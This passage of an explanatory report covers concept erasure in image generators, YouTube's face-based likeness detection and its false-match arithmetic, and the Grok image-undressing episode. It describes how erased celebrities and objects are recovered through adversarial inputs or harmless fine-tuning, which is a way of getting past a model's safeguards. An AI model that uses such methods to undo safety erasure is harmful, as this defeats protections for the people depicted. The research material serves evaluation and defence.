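|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.8% | 48.2% | 68.3% | 57.8% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 20.4% | 4.7% | 32.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 37.1% | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 24.1% | 5.0% | 38.3% |
| Receler | 0.8% | 23.0% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2% | 42.9% | 33.0% | 55.2% |

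UCE performs best overall here, with few misses and relatively little damage. Each test erases only one concept, though, so the results don't reflect UCE's weakness with long lists. Concept Ablation, an earlier method that trains the model to treat a name like a more general term, did the least damage but left a third of the character pictures intact. The character results depend on a vision-language model that identified Disney characters correctly only 83% of the time, so small differences between methods mean little.

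The figures below show the damage from erasing Pikachu. Each is the share of ten pictures, generated after the erasure, that showed the requested thing.

| Request | Original model | ESD | UCE | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey | 90% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Minion | 90% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Banana | 80% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Lemon | 90% | 30% | 70% | 50% | 10% |

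Pikachu shares its yellow colour with bananas, lemons and the Minions. In examples from Moon and colleagues, after Pikachu was erased, the MACE model drew a banana in the wrong colour, and the ESD and Receler models failed to draw one at all. *CRCE* (2025), a proposal for erasing a concept together with its close relatives, attributes such problems to ESD's training, which concentrates on the target and takes no account of which other concepts resemble it.

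This damage is harder for a company to notice than a wrongful block. A filter that mistakes a banana for Pikachu produces a refusal, which the user can report and the company can count. After a bad erasure, the user gets a poor picture of a banana and may assume the model generally draws fruit poorly.

### How erased concepts come back

A model that no longer draws a concept when prompted with its name may still be able to draw it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) calls this kind of erasure avoidance and distinguishes it from destruction, in which the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input.

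They tested the difference by trying to recover ten kinds of object and three art styles from models that had supposedly lost them. The table shows how often a classifier detected the erased concept, first with ordinary prompts and then in the recovery test that worked best against UCE. The last column shows how often the models generated unrelated things correctly.

| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, recovery test | Unrelated concepts |
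|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |

UCE and ESD-x mostly steer the model away from the concept rather than remove it. This fits their design, since both change only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. STEREO comes closer to destroying the concept. It searches for inputs that bring the concept back, then trains the model against them. But it also damaged unrelated concepts much more, and it was less secure than this test suggests, since the erased concept reappeared in 21.2% of its pictures in another recovery test.

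Celebrities may be easier to suppress than objects. In a recovery test by Moon and colleagues, every method kept the erased celebrity out of at least 95% of the pictures. But the study of objects used a different kind of recovery test, so the two results don't establish that celebrities are easier to suppress.

Erased people can also return when nobody is trying to recover them. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities with seven methods, then trained each model a little further on pictures of other celebrities, as a developer might do to improve its portraits. They repeated the experiment with Iron Man, using pictures of other characters for the further training. The table gives the share of pictures in which the erased person or character was recognisable.

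| Method | Celebrities, before further training | Celebrities, after | Iron Man, before | Iron Man, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69.3% | 0% | 36.7% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

The further training almost completely undid ESD's celebrity erasure, even though none of the new training pictures showed the erased people. The evidence on Iron Man is weaker because MACE's rate afterwards varied by about 17 percentage points between runs, so its rise could be chance.

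Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified, linear model. Erasure removes certain directions from the model's weights, and later training changes the weights in directions that depend on the new pictures. Where the two sets of directions overlap, training restores part of what erasure removed. Portraits of different people have much in common, so some overlap is very likely. The proof does not extend to real image generators, which are not linear, but it offers a plausible reason why harmless pictures have this effect.

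UCE did best in this experiment and worst in the recovery test above. Both results make sense if UCE only redirects a name. Training on other celebrities doesn't train the model to link "Tom Cruise" to his face again, so the redirection stays in place. But the model would still contain the face, and other inputs may produce it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues could not erase more than one character without badly damaging the characters they wanted to keep, so they limited their character experiment to Iron Man. Nintendo or Disney would presumably want a developer to erase dozens of characters.

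### Removing information and suppressing outputs

These failures have led some researchers to question the goal of "unlearning" as well as the methods. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that the word covers two aims. Removal means certain training data no longer influence the model. Suppression means the model, or the system around it, is less likely to produce certain outputs.

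Removal in their sense applies to particular items, such as a set of photographs. A developer can delete these from the training data and train a new model, but cannot find and delete them in the old model's weights the way one deletes a row from a database. "Spider-Man" is not a particular item. As with Snoopy, deleting the official pictures would leave others, such as pictures of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything red and blue, or everything about spiders, would remove far too much.

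Removal and suppression do not guarantee each other. Bogen and colleagues use CommonCanvas, an image model, to illustrate removal without suppression. Its training data contained none of Disney's own pictures of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs in which he appeared, yet it could still generate him when prompted with his name. ESD, UCE and MACE make an output less likely but do not guarantee that the training pictures have stopped influencing the weights, so Bogen and colleagues class methods of this type as suppression, alongside output filters.

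The distinction between removal and suppression matters in law. If a statute or court required a company to remove someone's photographs from a model, suppressing that person's name would probably not be enough. Suppression would probably also be insufficient if a court found that the weights contain a copy of a protected picture, as the US Copyright Office has suggested they can. If the law covers only what users receive, suppression may be enough, though it cannot be perfect, because no program can reliably apply the copyright test of substantial similarity to every picture, and a method that suppresses one version of Mickey Mouse may miss another.

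An output filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block him, so a company that removes him from its generator may still need to keep information about him elsewhere in its system.

### The case for erasing anyway

Gandikota and colleagues developed ESD mainly because other safeguards fail once a developer publishes a model's weights. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit pictures, but anyone running the model could switch it off. Because ESD changes the weights themselves, they argued that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The recovery and retraining experiments show that it can be circumvented, although undoing an erasure still takes more effort than disabling a separate filter.

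The results on harmless retraining weaken even this narrower defence, since users often train a published model further. Someone who wants better portraits may accidentally bring back an erased actor. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who should then be responsible, the developer who promised the erasure or the user who unknowingly reversed it. They still regard erasure as a valuable tool and hope their results will lead to methods that last through later updates.

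Erasure makes more sense for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because users can't retrain the model and the company can combine erasure with prompt filters and output classifiers. If a filter misses a request for a named actor, a model from which that actor has been erased will usually draw someone else. Bogen and colleagues accept that such methods can offer limited benefits, and suggest that policymakers judge them as reasonable best efforts rather than expect full compliance. They add that the law might treat a picture differently if a user could get it only through unusual, deliberate attempts.

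Whether stronger erasure is worthwhile depends on how much it damages the model's other abilities. STEREO made erased concepts harder to recover, but it also made the model much worse at unrelated concepts. Receler, which uses an added component and a mask to limit where the erasure applies, kept characters out of more than 99% of pictures in Moon and colleagues' recovery test, but its model drew a banana only one time in ten when asked for one. That may be acceptable for a model with a narrow purpose, such as making pictures of furniture, but it would be a poor trade-off for a general image generator.

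### How far results from Stable Diffusion carry over

Most of these numbers come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are far behind current image generators. Researchers are still building tools to compare the methods. *eval-unlearn* (September 2026) runs different methods on the same base model, scores them on nine measures and posts the results on a public leaderboard. This should make comparisons fairer, but a ranking on one model may not hold on another.

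ESD in its original form does not transfer directly to some newer models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), a study of offensive text in generated pictures, reports that ESD is fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because that model uses flow matching and a different noise schedule. This may overstate the difficulty, since ESD's central idea is to compare a prediction made with the name to one made without it, and a flow-matching network can make both. The same idea might therefore work with a modified training procedure.

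UCE and MACE rely on separate cross-attention layers that receive a fixed code for each word. Stable Diffusion 3 and similar diffusion transformers process the words and the picture together, so the words' codes change from layer to layer and no single matrix connects a name to a face. In Aerni and colleagues' experiment with invented people, a unified model stored the link between a name and a face in its language-model part, which an edit to the image part would not change.

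Safeguards that don't depend on a model's internal structure should carry over more easily to other models. *Concept Corrector* (2025) checks the image during generation and corrects it if an unwanted concept is appearing, without changing the model's weights. The paper reports that this works on PixArt, a diffusion transformer, and on several versions of Stable Diffusion. However, anyone who runs the model can leave out the check, so the method lacks the main advantage of erasure.

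*PIU* (2026) tries to erase individual people from Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates portraits from a face embedding instead of a written description. Redirecting "Tom Cruise" to "a person" doesn't work here, because the user supplies the face as numbers. The same problem affects any generator that accepts a reference image, and video generators that learn a face from a recording, as Sora 2 did with its cameos.

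The percentages from old models are therefore a poor guide to how often erasure would fail in a current one. The side effects are more likely to occur in current models too, because any model that draws both Pikachu and bananas has to use some of the same weights for both. The risk from later training probably remains for the same reason. Newer models may represent such concepts more separately, which would reduce both problems. But they may also have learned each celebrity from more pictures with better captions, which would make erasure harder.

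### Removing a character and licensing it back

Studios may not want their characters erased from image generators if they can earn money from the characters' use. *©Plug-in Authorization for Human Copyright Protection in Text-to-Image Model* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes separating a model into a base that cannot draw the character and an adapter, or plug-in, that restores this ability. A user who wants Mickey Mouse would pay to generate pictures with the Mickey plug-in. The model's provider would count how often people used the plug-in and pay Disney a share of the money.

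Their way of extracting a character, called Reverse LoRA, starts by teaching the model the opposite of what the developer wants. The program trains an adapter so that a general prompt for a cartoon character produces Mickey, even without his name. The adapter's weights, $w_L$, now represent what is specific to him. Subtracting them from the original weights $w$ gives a model without Mickey:

$$\tilde{w} = w - w_L$$

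Subtraction alone also damages the model's ability to draw other cartoon characters. The program therefore trains the adapter further on ordinary cartoon pictures, which the original model generates with "Mickey" as a negative prompt, until the reduced model $\tilde{w}$ can draw them again. Adding the finished adapter back restores the original model ($\tilde{w} + w_L = w$), which can draw Mickey. A separate procedure combines several adapters, so a user could pay for a picture with both Mickey and Darth Vader.

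Zhou and colleagues tested extraction on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a few characters, including Mickey, Darth Vader and R2-D2. They scored how much the pictures changed afterwards, with a higher score meaning a bigger change. The extracted character scored 131, compared with 50 for Concept Ablation. Other characters scored 17, compared with 15, so the stronger extraction did little extra damage. But a changed Mickey can still be recognisable, so a test with human judges or a character detector would give better evidence about infringement.

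Unlike ordinary erasure, the scheme gives studios a commercial reason to cooperate and records each use of a character. It would also suit actors who want to license their faces, though Zhou and colleagues tested it only on characters and artists' styles. The provider has to keep the plug-ins on its own servers for the payments to work, since otherwise users could download them and share them for free. Unofficial adapters for the same characters would also compete with the paid plug-ins.

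Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a provider would have to manage many plug-ins and might need to retrain them all whenever it updated the base model. They also have not studied how much the base model would deteriorate after many extractions. That deterioration could be the most serious obstacle, given that Suriyakumar and colleagues could not cleanly erase even two characters with any of their seven methods. Zhou and colleagues combined two plug-ins in their demonstration with characters, while Disney's licence for Sora covered more than 200 characters.

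## YouTube's likeness detection and the problem of lookalikes

Erasing a person from one model doesn't stop people from making videos of them with another. A video-sharing site can receive videos from any generator, so a check there can catch a fake even if the generator's developer did nothing to prevent it. YouTube runs such a check for faces, called likeness detection, and has offered it to adults generally since May 2026. But many people look alike, so software that examines millions of faces will find many that merely resemble someone on its list.

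### Enrolling a face

According to YouTube's help page, people who use the tool through a channel must be over 18, own or manage the channel, and agree to a biometric search. They upload a government ID and record a short video of their face, and YouTube may take up to five days to verify them. Sora used a similar recording to determine who could appear in its videos, whereas YouTube uses it to search videos that other people have posted. YouTube's software combines the recording with images from the person's own uploads to make a "likeness template", a numerical description of the face.

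YouTube then searches each new upload once for the faces of enrolled people. Possible matches go into a list for the enrolled person or someone who helps run the channel. For each video, they can request removal under YouTube's privacy rules, file a copyright request if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video up. YouTube decides whether to grant a privacy request. According to PPC Land's *YouTube expands likeness detection to politicians and journalists* (2026), the factors it considers include how realistic the video is, whether it carries an AI label, and whether it is parody.

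The help page says the list may include genuine footage, such as clips of a creator's own videos on other channels. In these cases, the software has identified the right person, but the video is not fake. The page also says the software will miss some fakes, which people can report themselves.

*YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a successful complaint can now lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely but does not count as a strike against the channel. An uploader can dispute a claim on four grounds: the person consented, the video is parody or in the public interest, it contains no AI-made or altered material, or the person does not appear in it. The last ground best fits a video of a lookalike. YouTube's announcement gave no deadline for reviewing disputes and no figure for how many succeed.

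### From a few celebrities to every adult

YouTube announced the project in December 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, a large Hollywood talent agency. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) lists MrBeast and Marques Brownlee among the first creators to test it. In October 2025, YouTube began offering it to everyone in the Partner Program, through which creators earn money from their videos, according to the company's *The latest news we announced in October*.

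In March 2026, YouTube extended likeness detection to a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists. It would not tell reporters who was in the group, even when they asked about President Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). In April, it added entertainers, who do not need their own channel to use the tool, according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. YouTube opened the tool to all adults in May, though it is still unavailable in some countries.

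YouTube applied likeness detection to faces before voices. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout) describes a plan to use speaking voices to make matches more accurate. *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) announced on 4 December that YouTube was starting to roll out a tool that finds AI imitations of participating artists' singing. TikTok has also introduced likeness detection for politicians and government officials, according to *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026).

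YouTube has said more about who can enrol in likeness detection than about what the tool finds. CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025) reports that more than 3 million Partner Program members were due to have access by the end of January 2026, though having access does not mean they enrolled. Amjad Hanif, who runs YouTube's products for creators, said early tests had gone well but gave no accuracy figures. He said the number of removals was low because people who looked at a match usually decided they were "OK with it".

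Agents and rights advocates told CNBC that confusion and lack of awareness were more likely reasons. Both explanations could be true, since Hanif was describing people who reviewed their matches, and others may never open the list. Removals could also be low if many matches were genuine clips or showed somebody else. The removal rate is weak evidence of accuracy without the number of matches and the reasons people left them up. Some people do regularly find fakes. Mikhail Varshavski, a physician known on YouTube as Doctor Mike, told CNBC that he reviews dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week.

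### Content ID looks for a file

YouTube often compares likeness detection to Content ID, its older copyright system. A copyright owner supplies a film or song, and the software reduces it to a fingerprint, a compact summary of the sound or pictures that survives changes such as compression. When an upload matches all or part of the original, Content ID can make a claim automatically. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* explains that the owner's settings then determine whether YouTube blocks the video, runs advertisements on it or only tracks its views. The result can vary by country.

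Content ID has the relatively simple task of checking whether an upload contains a particular recording. It would catch a scene copied from *Frozen* but could miss a newly generated video of Elsa, which may not share a single frame with the film. A new deepfake of Doctor Mike doesn't have to copy any existing video of him either, so likeness detection has to judge how closely two faces resemble each other. Proposed staydown duties would require platforms to keep removed material from returning. Platforms that rely on fingerprints to do this could block re-uploads of the same fake, but not new fakes of the same person.

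The two systems also give claimants different choices. A film studio can leave a copied clip online and collect the advertising revenue, but a person who makes a likeness claim gets no share. Hanif said in 2025 that YouTube was exploring a similar payment system for likenesses. Until it exists, enrolled people have no financial reason to claim fakes they don't mind, and they can't profit from mistaken claims against lookalikes.

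### How a face matcher decides

A typical face matcher works in four steps. One program finds the faces in a frame. A second rotates and scales each face so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network then turns each aligned face into a face embedding, usually a list of several hundred numbers. The matcher compares this list with the stored list for each person in the gallery, the set of enrolled people.

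The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For embeddings $u$ and $v$, the program declares a match if

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert} \geq t$$

where $t$ is the threshold. The left side is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and lower if they point in different directions. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person, adjusting it so that pictures of one person score high together and pictures of different people score low. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly. A bad photograph of the right person can score lower than a good photograph of their cousin.

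The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures both rates for algorithms that companies and universities submit. Its one-to-one test included more than 350 of them in March 2026. An algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th on border photographs, with a false non-match rate of 1.08% at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. So even an algorithm well below the top can be very accurate on this kind of picture. YouTube's task is harder because faces in videos may be small, blurred, in profile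 or behind sunglasses. YouTube does not say which algorithm or threshold it uses, so NIST's results show what is possible but not how well YouTube's tool works.

### Twins, relatives and strangers

An average false match rate hides large differences between pairs of people. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested NIST's algorithms on 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it would wrongly match one in 10,000 pairs of the same sex in a general collection of police photographs. The table gives the range for five of the most accurate algorithms.

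| People compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| General population, same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins, different sex | 2.9–16.2% |
| Fraternal twins, same sex | 78.3–84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5–99.6% |

Algorithms that did better on ordinary faces did no better on same-sex twins. The few that rarely confused identical twins were so inaccurate that they also failed to match two photographs of the same twin. Hanaoka and colleagues concluded that a threshold high enough to separate twins would reject too many true matches to be useful. Their threshold allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons. A stricter system, such as one set at one in a million, might confuse fewer fraternal twins but would not solve the problem for identical ones.

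One suggestion is to use skin texture to tell lookalikes apart, but this requires sharp pictures. One older method needed about 120 pixels between the eyes, and many faces in compressed video have far fewer. A generator could also smooth or invent the texture, making it poor evidence of whose face was copied.

About 3% of babies born in the United States in 2020 were twins or other multiples. Fraternal twins share about as many genes as ordinary siblings, so the results also suggest that brothers and sisters will cause false matches. The false match rate is probably lower for siblings of different ages, because the twins in the main set of photographs were the same age and had their pictures taken on the same day.

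Unrelated people can also look similar enough for face-recognition systems to match them. In a 2022 study in *Cell Reports*, Joshi, Esteller and colleagues tested 32 pairs of unrelated lookalikes whom the photographer François Brunelle had found around the world. Three face-recognition systems all matched 16 of the pairs. Brunelle had searched for striking resemblances, so the study does not measure how common such pairs are.

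Error rates also differ between demographic groups. NIST reported in 2019 that this was true of most of the algorithms it tested. When algorithms compared photographs of people from East Africa, false match rates were up to 100 times the baseline, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. In searches of 1.6 million police photographs, African American women had higher rates of false positives, according to *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019). Some algorithms did not show this pattern, and the fairest were also among the most accurate.

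The Security Industry Association, which represents security companies, points out that nearly all the false match rates in the country comparisons were below 1% outside Somalia. Rates that low are reassuring when a phone compares one face with its owner's, but not when a platform compares each face with thousands. In one example, the association cites a false match rate of 0.025% for Black men. At that rate, a man compared with 10,000 other people would have about a 92% chance of falsely matching at least one of them. These results are old and used a fairly loose threshold, and current algorithms are better. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose summary table dates from March 2025, still tracks differences by age, sex and race.

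All these tests use photographs of real people. A generated face can be recognisable to viewers but still differ from the real person in ways that lower its score. The classifier in the MACE experiments recognised nearly all the celebrities whom Stable Diffusion drew well, so software trained on photographs can work on generated faces. But models produce weaker likenesses of people who appear in fewer training pictures, and a threshold strict enough to exclude most lookalikes may also exclude these likenesses.

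### Ten million faces a day

Rare violations lead to many wrongful blocks, as with Sora's output checks, and a face matcher adds to the problem by comparing each face with everyone in the gallery. Suppose YouTube had 10,000 enrolled people and a false match rate of one in a million. These numbers, like the others in this example, are assumptions chosen for illustration. If $f$ is the false match rate and $N$ the size of the gallery, the chance that an innocent face matches at least one enrolled person is

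$$1-(1-f)^N = 1-(1-0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

Suppose the system checks 10 million faces a day, 0.1% of them are forbidden imitations of enrolled people, and it catches 95% of those. It correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 violations, but it also wrongly flags about 99,400 of the other 9,990,000 faces, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong.

With a million people enrolled, about 63% of innocent faces would falsely match someone enrolled. With all 3 million Partner Program members enrolled, it would be 95%. Bringing that back to 1% would require a false match rate of about one in 300 million.

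The next table shows how different changes would affect the first example. The stricter threshold reduces the false match rate to one in 10 million but catches only 90% of violations. The smaller gallery keeps 1,000 of the 10,000 people, and the violations are spread evenly among all 10,000. The AI check passes 95% of the matching fakes and 5% of the innocent matches.

| System | Right flags per day | Wrong flags per day | Violations missed |
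|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 enrolled | 9,500 | 99,400 | 500 |
| Stricter threshold | 9,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Only 1,000 enrolled | 950 | 10,000 | 9,050 |
| Added check for AI-made faces | 9,025 | 4,970 | 975 |
| 1 million enrolled, no other change | 9,500 | 6.3 million | 500 |

A stricter threshold helps a lot here because the assumed loss of real matches is small, but the loss could be much larger for poor-quality videos. A smaller gallery is attractive if a few people receive most of the abuse. For example, a platform could enrol only election candidates for a month before the vote. Everyone else would then lose the protection, including people who are not famous but are targeted by strangers or former partners.

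Checking whether the face is AI-made does best in the table, and YouTube's tool is meant to look for altered or generated faces. Most innocent faces belong to real people in ordinary footage, so a good check would remove most of the false matches. YouTube's warning about genuine clips shows that its check is imperfect. The approach also helps less as more people use AI on videos of themselves. If a lookalike uses software to translate her cooking video and adjust her lips to match, the check would correctly detect an AI-altered face and so would not remove the false match.

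Human review can correct many mistakes, but at one minute each, the 108,900 flags in the first example would take 1,815 hours a day to review, or about 227 eight-hour shifts. YouTube spreads out this work by having enrolled people review their own matches first. Each enrolled face is compared with 10 million uploaded faces a day at a false match rate of one in a million, so each person gets about ten false matches daily, however many other people enrol.

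Those reviews do become less useful as the gallery grows. With 10,000 people enrolled, each person also gets about one real violation a day. If a million enrol and the total number of violations stays the same, each person gets about one every 100 days and has to look through a thousand strangers in between. Most people would probably stop looking long before then.

The formula treats every comparison as independent, but real mistakes cluster. Most innocent uploaders would match nobody, while a film star's twin who posts every day could match every day. The average burden might look tolerable to YouTube even if a few uploaders kept receiving claims. The enrolled person can usually tell that a video shows someone else, and has no reason to claim it if it is harmless. They may be less careful with an embarrassing video of a lookalike, since viewers might also think it shows them.

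### What lookalikes may do with their own faces

People who resemble a celebrity can generally post videos of themselves, even if some viewers mistake them for the celebrity. Courts are less permissive when they sell the resemblance. In 1984 a New York court stopped Christian Dior from running an advertisement in which a lookalike, Barbara Reynolds, posed as Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. The court accepted that Reynolds could use the resemblance at parties, on television and in drama, but not in commercial advertising. A year later, a federal court restricted a Woody Allen lookalike's advertising work because customers might think Allen had endorsed the product, though a clear disclaimer could prevent that confusion.

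Lookalike cases depend on how someone uses a face and what viewers are likely to believe, and a similarity score measures neither. Suppose an advertiser hires a Tom Cruise lookalike, films him and uses AI to put him on a motorcycle. The lookalike has consented to the use of his own face, but Cruise may still have a claim. If the lookalike used the same software in a family holiday video, Cruise would have little to complain about, even though a face matcher could give both videos the same score.

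Courts have treated voices similarly. PPC Land describes a 2025 case in which a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to a voice actor for using an AI clone of his voice in commercial videos. The court applied the same standard it would apply to a human impersonator. This suggests that using AI does not create a loophole, and that a voice matcher alone could not distinguish a lawful performance from an unlawful one.

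YouTube's fourth ground for dispute protects lookalikes in principle, but they have to respond after a claim has blocked the video, and may have to prove whose face it shows. They could send identification or a new recording, but would then be giving YouTube more personal information because they resemble someone else. A record of successful disputes could spare them from repeating the process. However, YouTube would then have to recognise the lookalike reliably, which is difficult for its software to do with twins.

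### What it costs to search everyone

Enrolled people give up some privacy for the protection. YouTube may keep their full name, video and template for up to three years after they last signed in, though it deletes these when they turn the tool off. If this data leaked, they couldn't replace their face as easily as a password. CNBC reports that experts worried because the sign-up process referred to Google's general privacy policy, which allows AI training on public content, including biometric information. YouTube replied that Google had never trained AI models on creators' biometric data and that it was considering clearer wording.

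Dan Neely of Vermillio and Luke Arrigoni of Loti told CNBC that they would not advise their clients to enrol. Both run companies that monitor likenesses for celebrities, so they know the subject but also have a commercial interest in it. On its current help page, YouTube promises not to use enrolment data to train Google's generative models without consent. A separate optional setting lets YouTube use face and voice templates to improve likeness detection.

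The software has to examine every face in an upload to find enrolled people, including the faces of children and others who have not enrolled. YouTube says it immediately discards the data for everyone who is not enrolled. That protects their privacy but limits what the tool can find. Someone who enrols after discovering one fake cannot search for other fakes already on the site, because YouTube has kept no embeddings to compare with the new template. To find them, YouTube would have to either scan the old videos again or keep a face database of everyone who appears on the site.

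The computing needed for new uploads looks manageable by comparison. According to CNBC, users upload hundreds of hours of video every minute. If the figure were 500 hours and YouTube examined one frame per second, it would process about 2.6 billion frames a day. If finding and embedding the faces took 10 billion multiplications per frame, and one processor did 100 trillion a second, the work would take about 72 processor-hours a day. Real processors run below their maximum speed, and the video has to be decoded first, but even a hundred times as much work would need only about 300 processors.

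Examining all 30 frames in each second of video would take 30 times as much computation as examining one, and the extra frames would mostly show the same faces. Sampling one frame per second takes less computation but can miss a face that appears for half a second. Scanning the back catalogue is a much larger job because it contains more than 20 billion videos. Comparing the embeddings with the gallery adds fairly little computation, because each comparison needs only a few hundred multiplications and programs can search large lists efficiently. Wrong flags and the need for people to review them are therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

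### Why characters are harder to match than faces

A face matcher depends on a person's features being somewhat stable, and characters' features are much less so. Mickey Mouse has changed since 1928, fans draw him in their own styles, and a toy or costume may copy only his ears and shorts. Spider-Man usually has no visible face. A program that finds and measures human faces may not detect Pikachu, so a character detector has to be trained on varied pictures of each character or rely on a general model that can already recognize them.

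Character detectors make far more than one error in a million. The best one that Hoag and colleagues tested in 2026 misclassified about a third of their pictures, and Claude 3.5 flagged most of the imitations in the 2025 test of lookalike characters. Both tests contained many difficult pictures, so the error rate on ordinary uploads should be lower, but a platform would need it to be several orders of magnitude lower.

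As with faces, a longer list means more false matches. If each of 200 characters, about as many as Disney licensed for Sora, had its own detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unrelated pictures, and the detectors' mistakes were independent, about 18% of unrelated pictures would be flagged at least once. A single model covering all the characters might make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to distinguish an ordinary yellow toy from Pikachu and a home-made superhero from Superman.

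Such a model could also need much more computation than a face matcher. A vision-language model with 10 billion weights that breaks each frame into 1,000 pieces needs roughly 10 trillion multiplications per frame, a thousand times the number assumed for faces. A platform could first use a small classifier to flag suspicious frames and send only those to the larger model. The system could then catch only characters in frames the classifier flagged.

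Characters with public-domain versions add a problem that better recognition alone cannot solve, because one picture can combine Milne's public-domain Winnie-the-Pooh with features that Disney added. A face either belongs to the person in the template or does not, even if the software cannot tell, but the line between a character's protected and public-domain features may be legally disputed, and it moves as copyrights expire.

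Characters are in some ways easier to protect than people. There are far fewer valuable characters than people, and their owners can supply thousands of approved pictures without anyone handing over a passport or a face scan. With a short list, as in the *InGuard* tests, a company can also adjust the threshold for each character separately. Studios can pay staff to review matches, which most people with a YouTube channel cannot. A system that sends likely copies of 50 current characters to their owners for review is therefore much more plausible than one that automatically blocks everything resembling any character ever drawn. A self-published cartoonist would gain little from the 50-character system unless the platform accepted small owners too, which would lengthen the list and increase the number of wrong flags.

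## Grok and Civitai, where the user supplies the face

YouTube searches only for people who have enrolled, and most other controls also require someone to decide in advance whom to protect. A prompt filter needs a list of names, a data filter needs a list of people whose pictures should be removed, and concept erasure works only on a face the model has already learned. These controls don't cover a schoolteacher with forty holiday photographs on Instagram. A model probably hasn't learned her face, but a user can supply it by uploading her photograph.

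Users can supply a face in two ways. They can upload a reference image to a company's service and ask for it to be changed, as people did with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Or they can train an adapter on a few pictures and run it with an open-weight image model, which anyone can download. The best-known website for sharing such adapters is Civitai.

### What the photograph changes

An image editor converts the uploaded photograph into numbers and passes them to the network with the written instruction. Training rewards the network for carrying out the instruction and leaving everything else unchanged, including the face. People need this to change the background of a family photo, but it also means that improving the editor makes it better at reproducing a stranger's likeness.

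When a user uploads a photograph, the instruction can refer to the person as "her", so a name filter won't catch it. Erasing the person from the model also fails, because the face comes from the photograph. The company could run a face matcher on each upload, but protecting everyone would require a gallery of everyone's faces, and searching a gallery that large would produce an overwhelming number of false matches.

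### Grok's editing feature

On 29 December 2025, Musk's social network X launched a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with Grok. Users could remove the clothes of people in the photographs, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual positions, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A short written request was enough, and the results appeared on X itself. SpaceDaily reports that several countries banned Grok in response.

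The most detailed estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an estimated 23,000 of those 3 million were of children.

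With a sample this large, chance could move the 3 million figure by only about 1% either way. The figure of 23,000 for children is less certain because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could put the true number between roughly 18,500 and 27,500. Classification mistakes could affect both figures more than chance. The 23,000 is a central estimate of sexualised images that appear to show children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) instead describes it as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images.

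The New York Times separately estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. That is at least 200,000 a day, reasonably close to CCDH's 273,000 a day for men, women and children together. Neither total measures the number of victims, because one person may appear in hundreds of images. The totals also don't show which images were made from a photograph of someone who had not agreed.

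### Three weeks of restrictions

On 9 January 2026, X limited the feature to paying users, who could still make the same images. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. Engadget reported afterwards that the standalone Grok app still undressed real people, which suggests that xAI had applied the restrictions to one way of accessing the model but not another.

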